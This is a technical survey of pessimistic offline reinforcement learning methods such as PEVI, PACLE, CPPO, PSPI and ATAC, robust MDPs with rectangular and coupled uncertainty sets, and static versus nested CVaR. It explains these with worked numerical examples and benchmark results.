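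The per-step bound uses the expected norm of the features, E[√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)], which is 6.05 here. The policy-level bound uses the norm of the expected features, √(φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of φ over the policy's visits. In this example φ̄ is (0.8, 0), and its norm is 0.8. As in Li and colleagues' single-choice setting, the policy-level norm is never larger than the per-step one, and the two are equal when all the feature vectors point the same way. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, so with equal multipliers the per-step bound would need about 57 times as many records to match the policy-level one in this example. As Jiang and Xie put it in terms of coverage, PEVI needs data in every direction that the policy's features take, while the version-space argument needs data only in the direction of their average.

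A method that uses a version space can still be pessimistic about each point separately, rather than about the whole policy, if it takes the lowest value in the space at each point. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example with two possible responses to each prompt, in which the pointwise minimum over the remaining reward functions is 0 for both responses and so gives no basis for choosing between them. If every remaining function rewarded exactly one of the two, as with the two buttons, tossing a coin would guarantee an average reward of one half. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) also takes the pointwise minimum, in games where players hold private information. The purpose is to protect against opponents who exploit poorly covered regions, and that protection may justify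 a more severe estimate.

### The gain in linear problems

Xie and colleagues' theorem for linear problems still contains the expected norm, so it doesn't give the reduction from 6.05 to 0.8. But its error is of order √(d/n) times the coverage term, where d is the number of features, compared with √(d²/n) for PEVI. With 100 features, the bound is ten times smaller than PEVI's for the same data, or the learner needs a hundredth of the data for the same bound. This is because the candidate functions stay linear, with d weights each, whereas PEVI's penalised values also depend on a d-by-d matrix.

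Xie and colleagues state the improvement under the condition that the set of actions is finite and small. Their conference version used greedy policies, and Jinglin Chen found a mistake in its proof. Repairing that proof directly would have made the bound grow with the number of actions, so Xie and colleagues switched to softmax policies, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with the actions' scores. The stated rate holds for these policies. The improvement is relative to the basic form of PEVI, which does not use the data splitting that would remove a factor of √d from its multiplier.

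### The pessimistic actor-critic

In *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021) proved a bound that uses the norm of the expected features. The bound applies to their algorithm PACLE, which runs in reasonable time. PACLE works on episodes of H steps, with separate linear weights for each step, and alternates between a critic and an actor.

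An ordinary critic runs one regression per step, from the last step back to the first. PACLE's critic may add an error vector ξₕ to the regression weights at each step h, as long as √(ξₕᵀΣₕξₕ) ≤ αₕ, where Σₕ is the matrix in PEVI's penalty for that step. It chooses all the error vectors together to make the value at the initial state as low as possible. This minimization is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

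The actor then shifts the policy a little towards actions with high values under the critic's weights. The values stay linear after the critic alters them, so the actor only has to add a multiple of the critic's weights to its own. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a random mixture of the policies it produced.

When returns lie between −1 and 1 and the linear model is exact, the loss against any policy π is at most

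2 Σₕ αₕ √( φ̄ₕᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ φ̄ₕ ) + 4H √( log|A| / T )

where φ̄ₕ is the average feature vector of π at step h, |A| is the number of actions, and αₕ is of order √d up to logarithms. More rounds of computation shrink the last term without new data. Zanette and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the first term by more than a constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case, once there are at least 2d³H³ records. This closes the gap of order dH that Jin and colleagues left. PACLE's better algorithm accounts for a factor of √d of the improvement, and a harder set of test problems in the lower bound accounts for the rest.

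In this bound, errors can cancel within a step but not across steps. A single error vector applies to all the situations the policy might meet at step h, so errors at A and B offset each other. But the critic chooses a separate error vector for each step, and the bounds for different steps add up as the penalties in PEVI do. PACLE is therefore pessimistic about the policy as a whole, yet it still allows for the worst error at every step at once. In Xie and colleagues' discounted setting, one function serves for every step, so errors can also cancel over time.

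### Choosing the worst model

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply the same rule to models of the task. Their method, CPPO, starts from a class M of transition models and finds the one that makes the recorded next states most likely. It keeps every model whose predictions on the data are close to that model's, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over the kept models. The loss has the same form as before, with log|M| in place of log(|F||Π|).

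Uehara and Sun's bound has no |Π| term because whether a transition model fits the data does not depend on the policy being evaluated. One set of models therefore serves all policies, including those that use the whole history of the episode, and the guarantee covers all of them at once without loosening the bound. Xie and colleagues test value functions instead, and whether one fits the data does depend on the policy, so they need a separate version space for each policy and a guarantee that every version space contains its policy's true value function.

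CPPO also doesn't need completeness. It requires only that M contain the true model, and adding models to M can't break this condition, whereas adding functions to F can break completeness. But having the right model in the class is usually a stronger assumption than having the right value functions, because a model has to predict every detail of the next state, including details that never affect the return.

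The best policy against the worst model is still hard to compute. Uehara and Sun offer a Bayesian alternative that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy slightly within it. This needs no penalty or explicit worst case, but its guarantee holds only on average over tasks drawn from the prior, so it is weaker for anyone who doubts the prior.

### The price of comparing whole policies

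The guarantee has to hold for all policies at once, just as the bandit bounds had to hold for all arms. A task with 50 states and four actions has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies. If F contains a million functions and δ is 0.05, the logarithm in the bound rises from about 17 for a single policy to about 86 for all of them, so the learner needs about five times as much data for the same bound. This is a small increase for so many policies, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number.

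Computation is the larger problem, because the rule, followed literally, evaluates each of the 10³⁰ policies. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a practical algorithm called PSPI, for pessimistic soft policy iteration. In each round, it finds the function f that minimises f(s₀, π) plus λ times the estimated Bellman error of f for the current policy π, so a penalty replaces the hard threshold. To get the next policy, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηf(s, a)), with a small step size η, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At the start of each episode, the final agent picks a policy at random from all the rounds and follows it to the end.

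The small steps matter because the worst-case function depends on the policy. If the policy jumped to the best actions under the latest function, a different function could become the worst, and both could keep changing indefinitely. With small steps, the policies do almost as well, on average over the rounds, as any fixed policy would against the same sequence of functions. This argument relies on the fixed policy visiting the same states in every round. Jiang and Xie found that it carries over directly to a given uncertainty set of models only if the models differ in rewards alone, since different transitions would change which states the policy visits.

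PSPI's error shrinks more slowly with the amount of data, n, than the intractable rule's. After T rounds, part of the error is of order (T/n)^(1/3), because the policy can depend on T different functions and the bound must cover every combination of them. Another part is of order 1/√T, from stopping the updates early. Choosing T of order n^(2/5) balances the two parts and gives an overall error of order n^(−1/5). In linear problems the policy class doesn't grow with T, and the rate improves to n^(−1/3). Halving the error takes 32 times as much data in general and eight times as much in linear problems, compared with four times for the intractable rule.

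Rates are better in linear problems, where PACLE is tractable and has an error of order 1/√n. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a later result by Golowich and Moitra, who also choose the weights with the lowest initial value. Their error is of order 1/√n under completeness and coverage of a single policy, if the rewards are deterministic. For general function classes, the slow rates come from the tractable algorithms and their analysis, and nobody has shown that they are unavoidable given the data.

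A policy-level bound also guarantees less once an episode is under way. In the example with pairs A and B, the method lowers the value of each pair by 0.8. That is enough to give a lower bound on their average, but the true value at B could be 6.05 below the original estimate, so the lowered value at B is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. PEVI's value at B would still be a lower bound. This difference doesn't matter if the agent follows the chosen policy to the end and cares only about its average return from s₀, but it does if the agent uses the values to decide partway through whether to continue, stop or call for help.

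### Pessimism about the gain over existing behaviour

All of these methods have a setting for how much misfit to tolerate, and a bad choice can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATAC, which removes much of this danger by taking the worst case of how much a policy π gains over the data-collecting policy μ.

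For a candidate function f, the estimated gain is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the recorded states, where a is the recorded action. The critic picks the f that minimises this gain plus β times the Bellman error, and the actor searches for the policy with the highest resulting gain. If f is the true value function of π, the estimated gain equals (1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) and the Bellman error is zero. The critic's minimum cannot be higher than this, so it is a lower bound on the true gain. For π = μ, the estimated gain is zero for every f. The best policy therefore has a lower bound of at least zero, and its return is at least that of μ.

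This guarantee holds for every β ≥ 0, as long as F contains the true value functions and the policy class contains μ. With β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards and ATAC imitates the data, while a method that is pessimistic about the return fails. With N records, the guarantee holds up to a small error if β grows more slowly than N. Competing with policies better than μ requires β of order N^(2/3), and the shortfall relative to them then shrinks like N^(−1/3).

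Pessimism about the gain can also lead to a different choice. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. In one, the existing policy earns 50 and a new policy earns 55. In the other, the existing policy earns 70 and the new one earns 60. The new policy has the better worst-case return, but it might earn 10 less than the existing policy, so ATAC's criterion keeps the existing one. Minimax regret is a third criterion, which compares each policy with the best one for each possibility. The first two criteria mostly agree when there is enough data and the threshold is well chosen, because the data come from the existing policy and show what it earns.

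In 2022, Cheng and colleagues tested a neural-network version of ATAC on D4RL, a set of simulated robot-control tasks in which a score of 100 means roughly expert performance. On a two-legged walker with data of mixed quality, ATAC scored 92.5 and CQL scored 32.6. COMBO, which adds a learned model to CQL's approach, scored 56.0, and IQL, which avoids evaluating actions absent from the data, scored 73.9. On a running robot with random data, ATAC scored only 3.9, against 35.4 for CQL, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to keeping ATAC's learning rate fixed across tasks. A variant that was pessimistic about the return itself, in effect the first deep version of PSPI, usually did worse than ATAC. For example, it scored 46.5 on a hopping task with partly expert data, where ATAC scored 111.9.

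The comparison favours ATAC somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues chose β for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the simulator, but took the other methods' scores from those methods' original papers. The evidence that ATAC is robust to β is more relevant to the theory. On one hopping dataset, ATAC beat the existing behaviour for every β from 0.01 to 10, while pessimism about the return did so only in a narrow range. On data from human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks, however, neither ATAC nor any of the methods compared with it matched the demonstrators. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class didn't contain the humans' behaviour, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

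The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version, since it assumes a function that exactly minimises the critic's objective. Estimating the Bellman error properly requires an inner optimisation that is hard to tune with neural networks, so the implementation uses a loss that compares the critic partly with itself and partly with a delayed copy. Jiang and Xie argue that updates of this kind break the link between the start of the task and its later steps. These updates work backwards and treat the later values as fixed while fitting the earlier ones. Lowering the value at the start therefore hardly affects the later values, which would have to change to give one coherent worst case.

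The actor also departs from the theory. The proof is for an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately and returns a mixture of all the policies it produces. A policy network shares its parameters between states, so improving the action in one state can worsen it in another. Good average performance on the recorded states also doesn't ensure good performance on the states that a better policy would visit. Jiang and Xie list efficient optimisation over such a policy class as an open problem.

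## Worst-case dynamics chosen state by state or all at once

CPPO is one way to find the best policy against the worst of a set of transition models, a problem that operations researchers have studied since the 1970s under the name of robust MDPs. The difficulty depends mainly on the shape of the set. The problem is not much harder than an ordinary MDP if nature, the imagined adversary, can pick each state's transition probabilities separately, but it is usually intractable if the choice in one state restricts the choice in another. Researchers commonly handle the intractable case by replacing the set with a larger one in which nature can choose separately for each state, which allows combinations of transition probabilities that the evidence does not support.

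### A game against nature

A transition model P has one row for each state s and action a, which lists the probability of each next state s′. With U for the uncertainty set and R(π, P) for the expected discounted return of policy π under model P, the decision maker wants the policy that achieves

max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P)

In the standard version of the game, nature picks one model and keeps it throughout. If U contains the true model with probability 95%, the resulting policy earns at least the max-min value with at least that probability, whatever the shape of U. Enlarging U keeps this guarantee valid but lowers that value.

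A set is rectangular by state and action, or (s,a)-rectangular, if every row has its own candidates and the set contains every combination of them. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the theory of these sets in 2005. In a typical example, each row can differ from the observed frequencies by up to some distance. PEVI's penalties have a similar effect.

A set is rectangular by state, or s-rectangular, if nature can choose freely between states, while the rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) gave an influential treatment. In a typical example, nature has a budget in each state that limits the total deviation across all the actions there. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, note that this makes the model less conservative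 and typically leads to better policies, for example when the set comes from data.

A general set need not have either structure. For example, it may limit the total deviation over the whole table of probabilities, so a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. Below, a coupled set is one that links different states in this way.

### The robust Bellman update

For an s-rectangular set, the robust version of value iteration repeats the following update in every state, where Uₛ contains the candidate rows for state s:

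v(s) ← max over π(·|s) of min over P(s) in Uₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature's choice for one action does not affect the others, and the update simplifies to

v(s) ← max over a of min over p in Uₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds reduce the error by a factor of at least 1,000.

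The update takes a separate minimum in each state, and the minimizing rows together form a complete transition model. A rectangular set contains this model, so the worst case can occur in every state at once and the update converges to the true worst-case value. A coupled set may not contain it. The update still converges, but to a lower bound on the worst-case value that can be far too low.

Grand-Clément explains this from nature's side of the game. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces its own MDP, in which its "action" in state s is a choice from Uₛ. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve partly because an agent can choose its action in each state independently. Under rectangularity, nature can also choose independently in each state.

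Some deterministic policy is always optimal with an (s,a)-rectangular set, but with an s-rectangular set the agent may have to randomise, as in a task adapted from one of Grand-Clément's examples. An agent is in a room with two exits. When tried, the left exit opens with probability p and gives a reward of 1, and the right exit opens with probability 1 − p and gives a reward of 2. After a failure the agent tries again, and each step halves the value of later rewards. Nature can pick any p from 0 to 1. If the agent always tries the same exit, nature can lock it, so the guarantee is 0. Locking one exit opens the other, so the agent can guarantee about 0.85 by trying the left exit with probability √3 − 1 (about 73%) at each step.

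The rectangular extension of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. It keeps the same candidates for each part of the table and allows every combination of them. In the room with two exits, the (s,a)-rectangular extension allows p = 0 for the left exit and p = 1 for the right one. Both exits are then locked, so every policy has a guarantee of 0, although no single value of p locks both.

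### What nature sees before choosing

The shapes of the uncertainty set also correspond to what nature, the adversary, knows when it chooses transition probabilities. Grand-Clément shows this by letting nature choose new probabilities at every step, always from the original set.

| What nature sees before choosing | Constraints that still bind | Equivalent set |
|---|---|---|
| The current state and action | None between rows | The (s,a)-rectangular extension |
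| The current state only | Those between actions in that state | The s-rectangular extension |
| Neither | All of them, but only within one step | No rectangular set in general |

If nature sees the state and the action before choosing, it picks only one row, so constraints between rows don't matter. If it sees only the state, it must pick a row for every action in that state. If it sees neither, it must pick a whole table from the set.

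For a stationary policy, whose choice depends only on the current state, the first two rows of the table are exact equivalences. Nature can then do no more harm by changing its choice at every step than by picking a single model from the extension and keeping it. Pessimism over the (s,a)-rectangular extension is therefore pessimism per step, even though the formula has a single minimum over whole models.

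Hiding the current state from nature does not always help the agent. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The next state is state 1 with an unknown probability λ that does not depend on the current state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in state 1, nature can lower the return only to about 4.99 out of a possible 10 if it must keep λ fixed. If λ can change at every step, a nature that sees the current state can always send the agent to the other one, which gives a return of 0. A nature that doesn't see the state can do the same by alternating λ between 0 and 1, since it then always knows where the agent is.

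When the model is fixed, the agent can also learn from what it sees. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a good state that pays 1 and the other to a bad state that pays 0, after which the agent returns to the buttons. The discount factor is again 0.9. If the agent ignores what it has seen, the highest expected return it can guarantee is 2.37, by pressing each button half of the time. If it watches where the first press leads and then always presses the good button, it can guarantee 4.29.

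This advantage depends on the set containing only those two models. If it also contains every mixture of them, nature can make the buttons equally good, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. Grand-Clément shows that using the history never improves the guarantee for a closed s-rectangular set that contains all mixtures of its members. The same is true of (s,a)-rectangular sets, even without the mixtures.

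### Errors that no single model contains

Grand-Clément's "rank-one" example shows how large the loss from an extension can be. There are two states, and the next state is state 1 with an unknown probability p, whatever the current state and action. (The name comes from linear algebra, where a table with identical rows has rank one.) At each step the agent bets on whether the state will stay the same or change. A wrong bet gives a reward of −1. A correct bet gives 0 if the agent bet on staying and 1 if it bet on changing. The agent starts in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

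The best stationary policy bets on staying two thirds of the time in both states. Its expected reward in state 1 is

⅔ × (−(1 − p)) + ⅓ × ((1 − p) − p) = −⅓

for every p, and the same holds in state 2. The guaranteed return is therefore −⅓ / (1 − 0.9), or about −3.33.

A policy that learns can do better. It plays the same mixture for two steps, then bets based only on the state it reached after the first step. If that was state 1, it always bets that the next state will be state 1, and otherwise it always bets on state 2. Its expected reward for each of these later steps is −p(1 − p), which is lowest when p is ½, at −¼. The guaranteed return is −0.33 − 0.30 − 2.03, or about −2.66.

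This policy is not optimal, since it ignores everything after the first step. Even an agent that knew p from the start would get only −1.33 in the worst case, at p = ⅔, so no learning policy can guarantee more than that. With one observation, this policy closes about a third of the gap between −3.33 and −1.33.

| What nature can choose | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| One p for the whole task, agent ignores its history | −3.33 |
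| One p for the whole task, agent can learn | Between −2.66 and −1.33 |
| A separate p for each state | −3.33 |
| A separate p for each state and action | −10 |

With a separate p for each state, nature can set it to ⅔ in state 1 and ⅓ in state 2. Both bets then have an expected reward of −⅓ in both states, so even an agent that knew the whole model could do no better. With a separate p for each state and action, nature can make the state change whenever the agent bets on staying, and vice versa, so the agent loses 1 at every step. Neither combination is possible if p is a single number.

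The figure of −10 is right if an opponent sees each bet and then moves the state. If p is fixed and uncertain only because data are scarce, −10 is too cautious by more than 7 points.

Rectangular sets also make poor use of data when there are many states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that sets with good statistical properties, such as ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate, are often not rectangular. Suppose 100 states each have one uncertain probability, the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed, and being off by one standard error in any state lowers the policy's return by 1. A rectangular set that contains the truth with 95% confidence has to allow for about 3.5 standard errors in every state at once, so its worst case lowers the return by about 350. An ellipsoid with the same confidence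 limits the sum of the squared errors, measured in standard errors, to about 124, so its worst case lowers the return by about 112.

The ellipsoid does better because it rules out large errors occurring in all states together. It is still quite cautious, since two standard errors of the total would be only 20, but it protects every policy at once, which that smaller allowance does not.

### Why coupled sets are hard

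For a coupled set, even the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard to compute, which means that no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to its start.

In the proof, the states are the points of the network, and nature moves the agent along the links between them. The agent has no choices and earns 1 on every visit to its home point, so nature lowers the return by keeping it away from home for as long as possible. The coupling requires the probabilities of moving into each point to add up to 1, just as the probabilities of moving out do. With n points, this limits the average time between visits home to n steps. The return can then fall as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ)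 only if some route visits all n points before coming home. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

Problems with small or simple uncertainty sets can be hard too. Finding the best policy against two transition models is NP-hard, and so is evaluating a policy over a rank-one set when there are many states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. By contrast, if only the rewards are uncertain and there are finitely many candidate reward functions, linear programming solves the coupled problem.

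*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. Grand-Clément's version of the theorem assumes that the set is closed and contains all mixtures of its members. The robust Bellman update then gives the right value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular.

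The proof needs only tasks with a single decision. In the earlier example, state A gives a reward of 1 − t and a gamble in state B gives 2t − 1, for one unknown t. The update sets t to 1 in state A and 0 in state B, so its value is 0, although the best plan guarantees 1/4. The best action in B also depends on how likely the agent is to start there. Grand-Clément proves that, among sets of this kind, only s-rectangular ones always allow a single policy that is best for every starting distribution.

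The theorem requires the update to work for every reward function, so a coupled set may still be easy to handle in a particular task or if the agent has extra information.

### A limited number of deviations

One way to weaken nature is to limit how often it can deviate from a nominal model, such as the best estimate from the data. Mannor, Mebel and Xu named this approach "Lightning does not strike twice". Its adaptive form allows nature to deviate at most k times along any trajectory, so the limit applies per episode.

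Suppose that a robot earns 1 for each of 100 crossings it completes, and that every crossing succeeds under the nominal model. A deviation gives one crossing a 50% chance of failure. The effect of the limit depends heavily on what a failure costs:

| Cost of a failed crossing | No deviations | At most three | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for that crossing | 100 | 98.5 | 50 |
| The rest of the trip | 100 | 13 | 1 |

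If a failure ends the trip, nature uses its three deviations at the first three crossings, and the robot gets past all three only one time in eight. The value is still very pessimistic despite the limit, because a few early errors can ruin the whole episode.

Dynamic programming works here if the state also records b, the number of deviations that nature has left. While b is above zero, nature chooses the worse of two options, and the update is

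v(s, b) ← max over a of min { E₀[ r + γ v(s′, b) ], min over p in Uₛₐ of Eₚ[ r + γ v(s′, b − 1) ] }

where E₀ is the average under the nominal row and Eₚ is the average under row p. Once b reaches zero, only the nominal option remains. The method needs k + 1 copies of each state, which is cheap for small k.

However, the agent has to know b, so it must be able to tell when nature has deviated. In most applications it sees only the next state, and a deviation can look like ordinary bad luck. In the robot example, a failed crossing would reveal a deviation, but a crossing with a 50% chance of failure often succeeds, which would leave the deviation undetected.

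Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which nature's past choices may restrict its future ones. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of future states, nature's past choices can leave it with at most k different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because past choices never restrict future ones. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1, because nature may have anywhere from 0 to K deviations left.

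The algorithm adds a label to each state showing which options remain, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. This factor can be large. If the uncertainty set is a union of ten s-rectangular sets, the past may rule out any of the ten except the true one, so the remaining sets can form any one of up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups. The method also assumes that the agent sees nature's past choices and visits each state at most once per episode. Grand-Clément notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to tasks without a fixed end.

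### Shared factors

Another kind of coupling arises when many parts of a task depend on the same few unknowns. In an r-rectangular set, each row is a mixture of r factors:

P(·|s, a) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ

Each factor wᵢ is an uncertain distribution over next states with its own set of candidates, and nature chooses each factor independently. The weights uₛₐ(i) are known. For example, the factors could be types of weather whose effects on a delivery network are uncertain, while the chance of each type on each route is known.

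The first papers on these sets presented them as tractable, but Grand-Clément explains that they are tractable only if rewards do not depend on the next state. That condition is harmless in an ordinary MDP, where we can replace each reward with its average over next states, but when the transitions are uncertain, that average is uncertain too. The coupling matters in the rank-one example because the bets there depend on the next state.

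If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the worst candidate for each factor is the one that gives the lowest expected value of the next state. This candidate is the worst for every row that uses the factor, so nature can choose the worst case for all rows at once despite the coupling. Every stationary policy therefore has the same worst-case return over the r-rectangular set as over its (s,a)-rectangular extension.

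So r-rectangular sets are easy to solve under this condition because they are no less pessimistic than their extensions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* concludes more generally that non-rectangular sets compatible with dynamic programming do not give a different assessment of a policy. Factors can still reduce overcaution indirectly, because records from many state-action pairs help estimate the same factor, so its set of candidates can be smaller.

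### Faster algorithms and coupled sets

Practitioners can probably reduce overcaution most easily by moving from (s,a)-rectangular to s-rectangular sets. Solving problems with s-rectangular sets used to be slow because each update requires solving a max-min problem in every state, rather than a simple minimization for each action. Ho and colleagues reduce the max-min problem to a small number of projections, each of which finds the distribution closest to the nominal one under a simple constraint. Their method works with several common measures of deviation, including the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In their experiments, it was several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

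Some methods run faster by making nature stronger. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier one by Derman and colleagues that solves robust MDPs almost as fast as ordinary ones. It lets nature choose "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to 1, so its policies can be overcautious even for an s-rectangular set.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* also makes progress on coupled sets, using sets based on an Lp norm, a family of distance measures that includes the 1-norm and 2-norm. A single limit on the total deviation over the whole table gives a union of many (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the limit among the rows. Evaluating a policy over any one of these sets is easy, but finding the division that does the most harm is hard. In the example with 100 states, the worst division is equal, giving each state about 1.1 standard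 errors instead of the 3.5 in the rectangular set.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* improves the policy directly, using the gradient of its worst-case return, instead of using dynamic programming. It presented the first complete solution scheme for coupled sets with a guarantee of global optimality. The guarantee covers the final policy's quality, not the time needed to find it. Since the problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve it for every coupled set in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

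## Risk measured at every step or once per episode

Robust MDPs account for uncertainty about the transition probabilities, while a risk measure accounts for bad luck when those probabilities are known. It reduces the distribution of outcomes to one number. The agent can apply the measure once, to the total for the episode, or at every step. Over a hundred steps, the two results can differ by a factor of ten.

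### Static and nested CVaR

Researchers in this field mostly measure outcomes as costs, so higher numbers are worse. Their most common risk measure, CVaR, is then the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible cost as α shrinks. A normally distributed cost with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases and averages 2.063 in those cases, so its CVaR at 5% is 2.063. The threshold of 1.645 is the value at risk, which does not depend on how far the worst costs exceed it.

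Static risk is one measure ρ applied to the episode's total cost. Nested risk, which Ruszczyński adapted to MDPs in 2010, starts from the last step and works backwards, applying a one-step measure each time:

static: ρ( Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_H )

nested: ρ₁( Z₁ + ρ₂( Z₂ + … + ρ_H( Z_H ) … ) )

Here Z_t is the cost at step t, and ρ_t is the measure given everything that happened before step t.

Suppose an episode has 100 independent costs, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so its static CVaR at 5% is 10 × 2.063, or about 20.6. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards from the last step. The last cost has a CVaR of 2.063 whatever came before, so it adds a constant to the previous step's risk, and each earlier step adds another 2.063 in the same way. The nested CVaR is therefore 100 × 2.063, or about 206.

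As with the independent errors in the earlier 100-step example, the spread of the total grows only like √H, while the nested measure adds a full allowance at each of the H steps, so the ratio is √H. This difference can easily change a decision. An agent using the nested measure would accept a certain cost of 100 to avoid all 100 costs, although their total exceeds 100 in fewer than one in 10²³ episodes.

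For normal costs with known correlations, let s_t be the standard deviation of the change in the forecast total at step t. The static CVaR is then 2.063 × √(Σs_t²) above the mean, and the nested CVaR is 2.063 × Σs_t above it. The ratio of the nested margin to the static margin is √H if s_t is the same at all H steps, and smaller if some steps reveal more about the total than others.

| The 100 costs | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Ratio |
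|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20.6 | 206 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two | 147 | 683 | 4.7 |
| Identical, so the first reveals the rest | 206 | 206 | 1 |

The ratio also depends on the mean. If each independent cost had a mean of 1, the two figures would be 120.6 and 306, but their margins above the mean would not change.

### One budget for the episode or one for each step

CVaR is also a worst-case average, which connects it to robust MDPs. An imagined adversary may multiply the probability of any trajectory by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. When α is 5%, the adversary does the most harm by making the worst 5% of trajectories 20 times as likely and ruling out the rest. Godbout and Durand (2025) describe 1/α as a perturbation budget in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

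With static CVaR at the 5% level, the adversary can make a trajectory at most 20 times as likely, and all steps of the episode share this budget. If the adversary makes a bad first transition four times as likely, a factor of five remains for the later steps. Equivalently, the risk level rises from 5% to 20%. Once it reaches 100%, the budget is used up and the agent minimizes only the average of the remaining costs. With nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new factor of 20 at every step, so a two-step trajectory can become 400 times as likely.

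In the example with 100 independent costs, the adversary can raise the mean of each cost by 0.206 under the shared budget, which is the average cost per step in the worst 5% of episodes. With a new budget at every step, the adversary can raise each mean by 2.063.

The adversary can also save its budget for later. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, give an example with a starting level of 40% and two possible next states. The level rises to 50% in the state with poorer prospects, which has a 60% probability. It falls to 25% in the better state, so the agent has to be more cautious there. The average of the new levels, weighted by probability, is still 40%.

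### How far apart the two can be

Repeating CVaR at every step can greatly overstate the static risk when a loss requires several things to go wrong. Suppose an accident costs 100 and happens only if two independent safeguards fail, each with a probability of 5%. The probability of an accident is 0.25%, so the static CVaR at 5% is 5. The nested CVaR, which is calculated step by step, is much higher. After the first safeguard fails, there is a 5% chance of losing 100, so the CVaR at that point is 100. The first failure also has a 5% chance, so the CVaR at the start is 100 too, as if the accident were certain. Adding a third independent safeguard with the same failure probability lowers the static CVaR to 0.25 but leaves the nested CVaR at 100.

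This is the largest possible overstatement for nonnegative costs. Over two steps, the nested CVaR is at most 1/α times the static CVaR, and each further step multiplies that bound by 1/α.

However, nested CVaR is not always the more cautious measure. Suppose the agent tosses a coin. Heads costs 20 for certain, while tails brings a 1% chance of a cost of 100. After the toss, the CVaR at 5% is 20 either way, so the nested CVaR is 20. But the worst 5% of all cases consist of 0.5% that cost 100 and 4.5% that cost 20, so the static CVaR is 28. (A sure cost of 24 is therefore better than the coin toss beforehand and worse afterwards, a reversal that nested measures avoid.)

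Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove which combinations of one-step measures always give a bound on the static risk. Replacing CVaR with a plain average at any stage gives a lower bound. Replacing it with the worst case gives an upper bound only if the replacement comes at the end. The coin example shows why the order matters:

| Measure for the toss | Measure for the cost after it | Value | Always a bound on static CVaR? |
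|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | CVaR | 20 | No |
| CVaR | Average | 20 | Lower |
| Average | CVaR | 20 | Lower |
| Worst case | CVaR | 20 | No |
| CVaR | Worst case | 100 | Upper |

Nested CVaR can understate the static risk, but by much less than it can overstate it. Over two steps with no negative costs, the static CVaR is at most 2 − α times the nested CVaR, or 1.95 times at the 5% level. A variant of the coin example comes close to this limit. If heads has a probability of 5% and tails brings a one-in-10,000 chance of a cost of 10,000, the nested CVaR is still 20, but the static CVaR is about 39.

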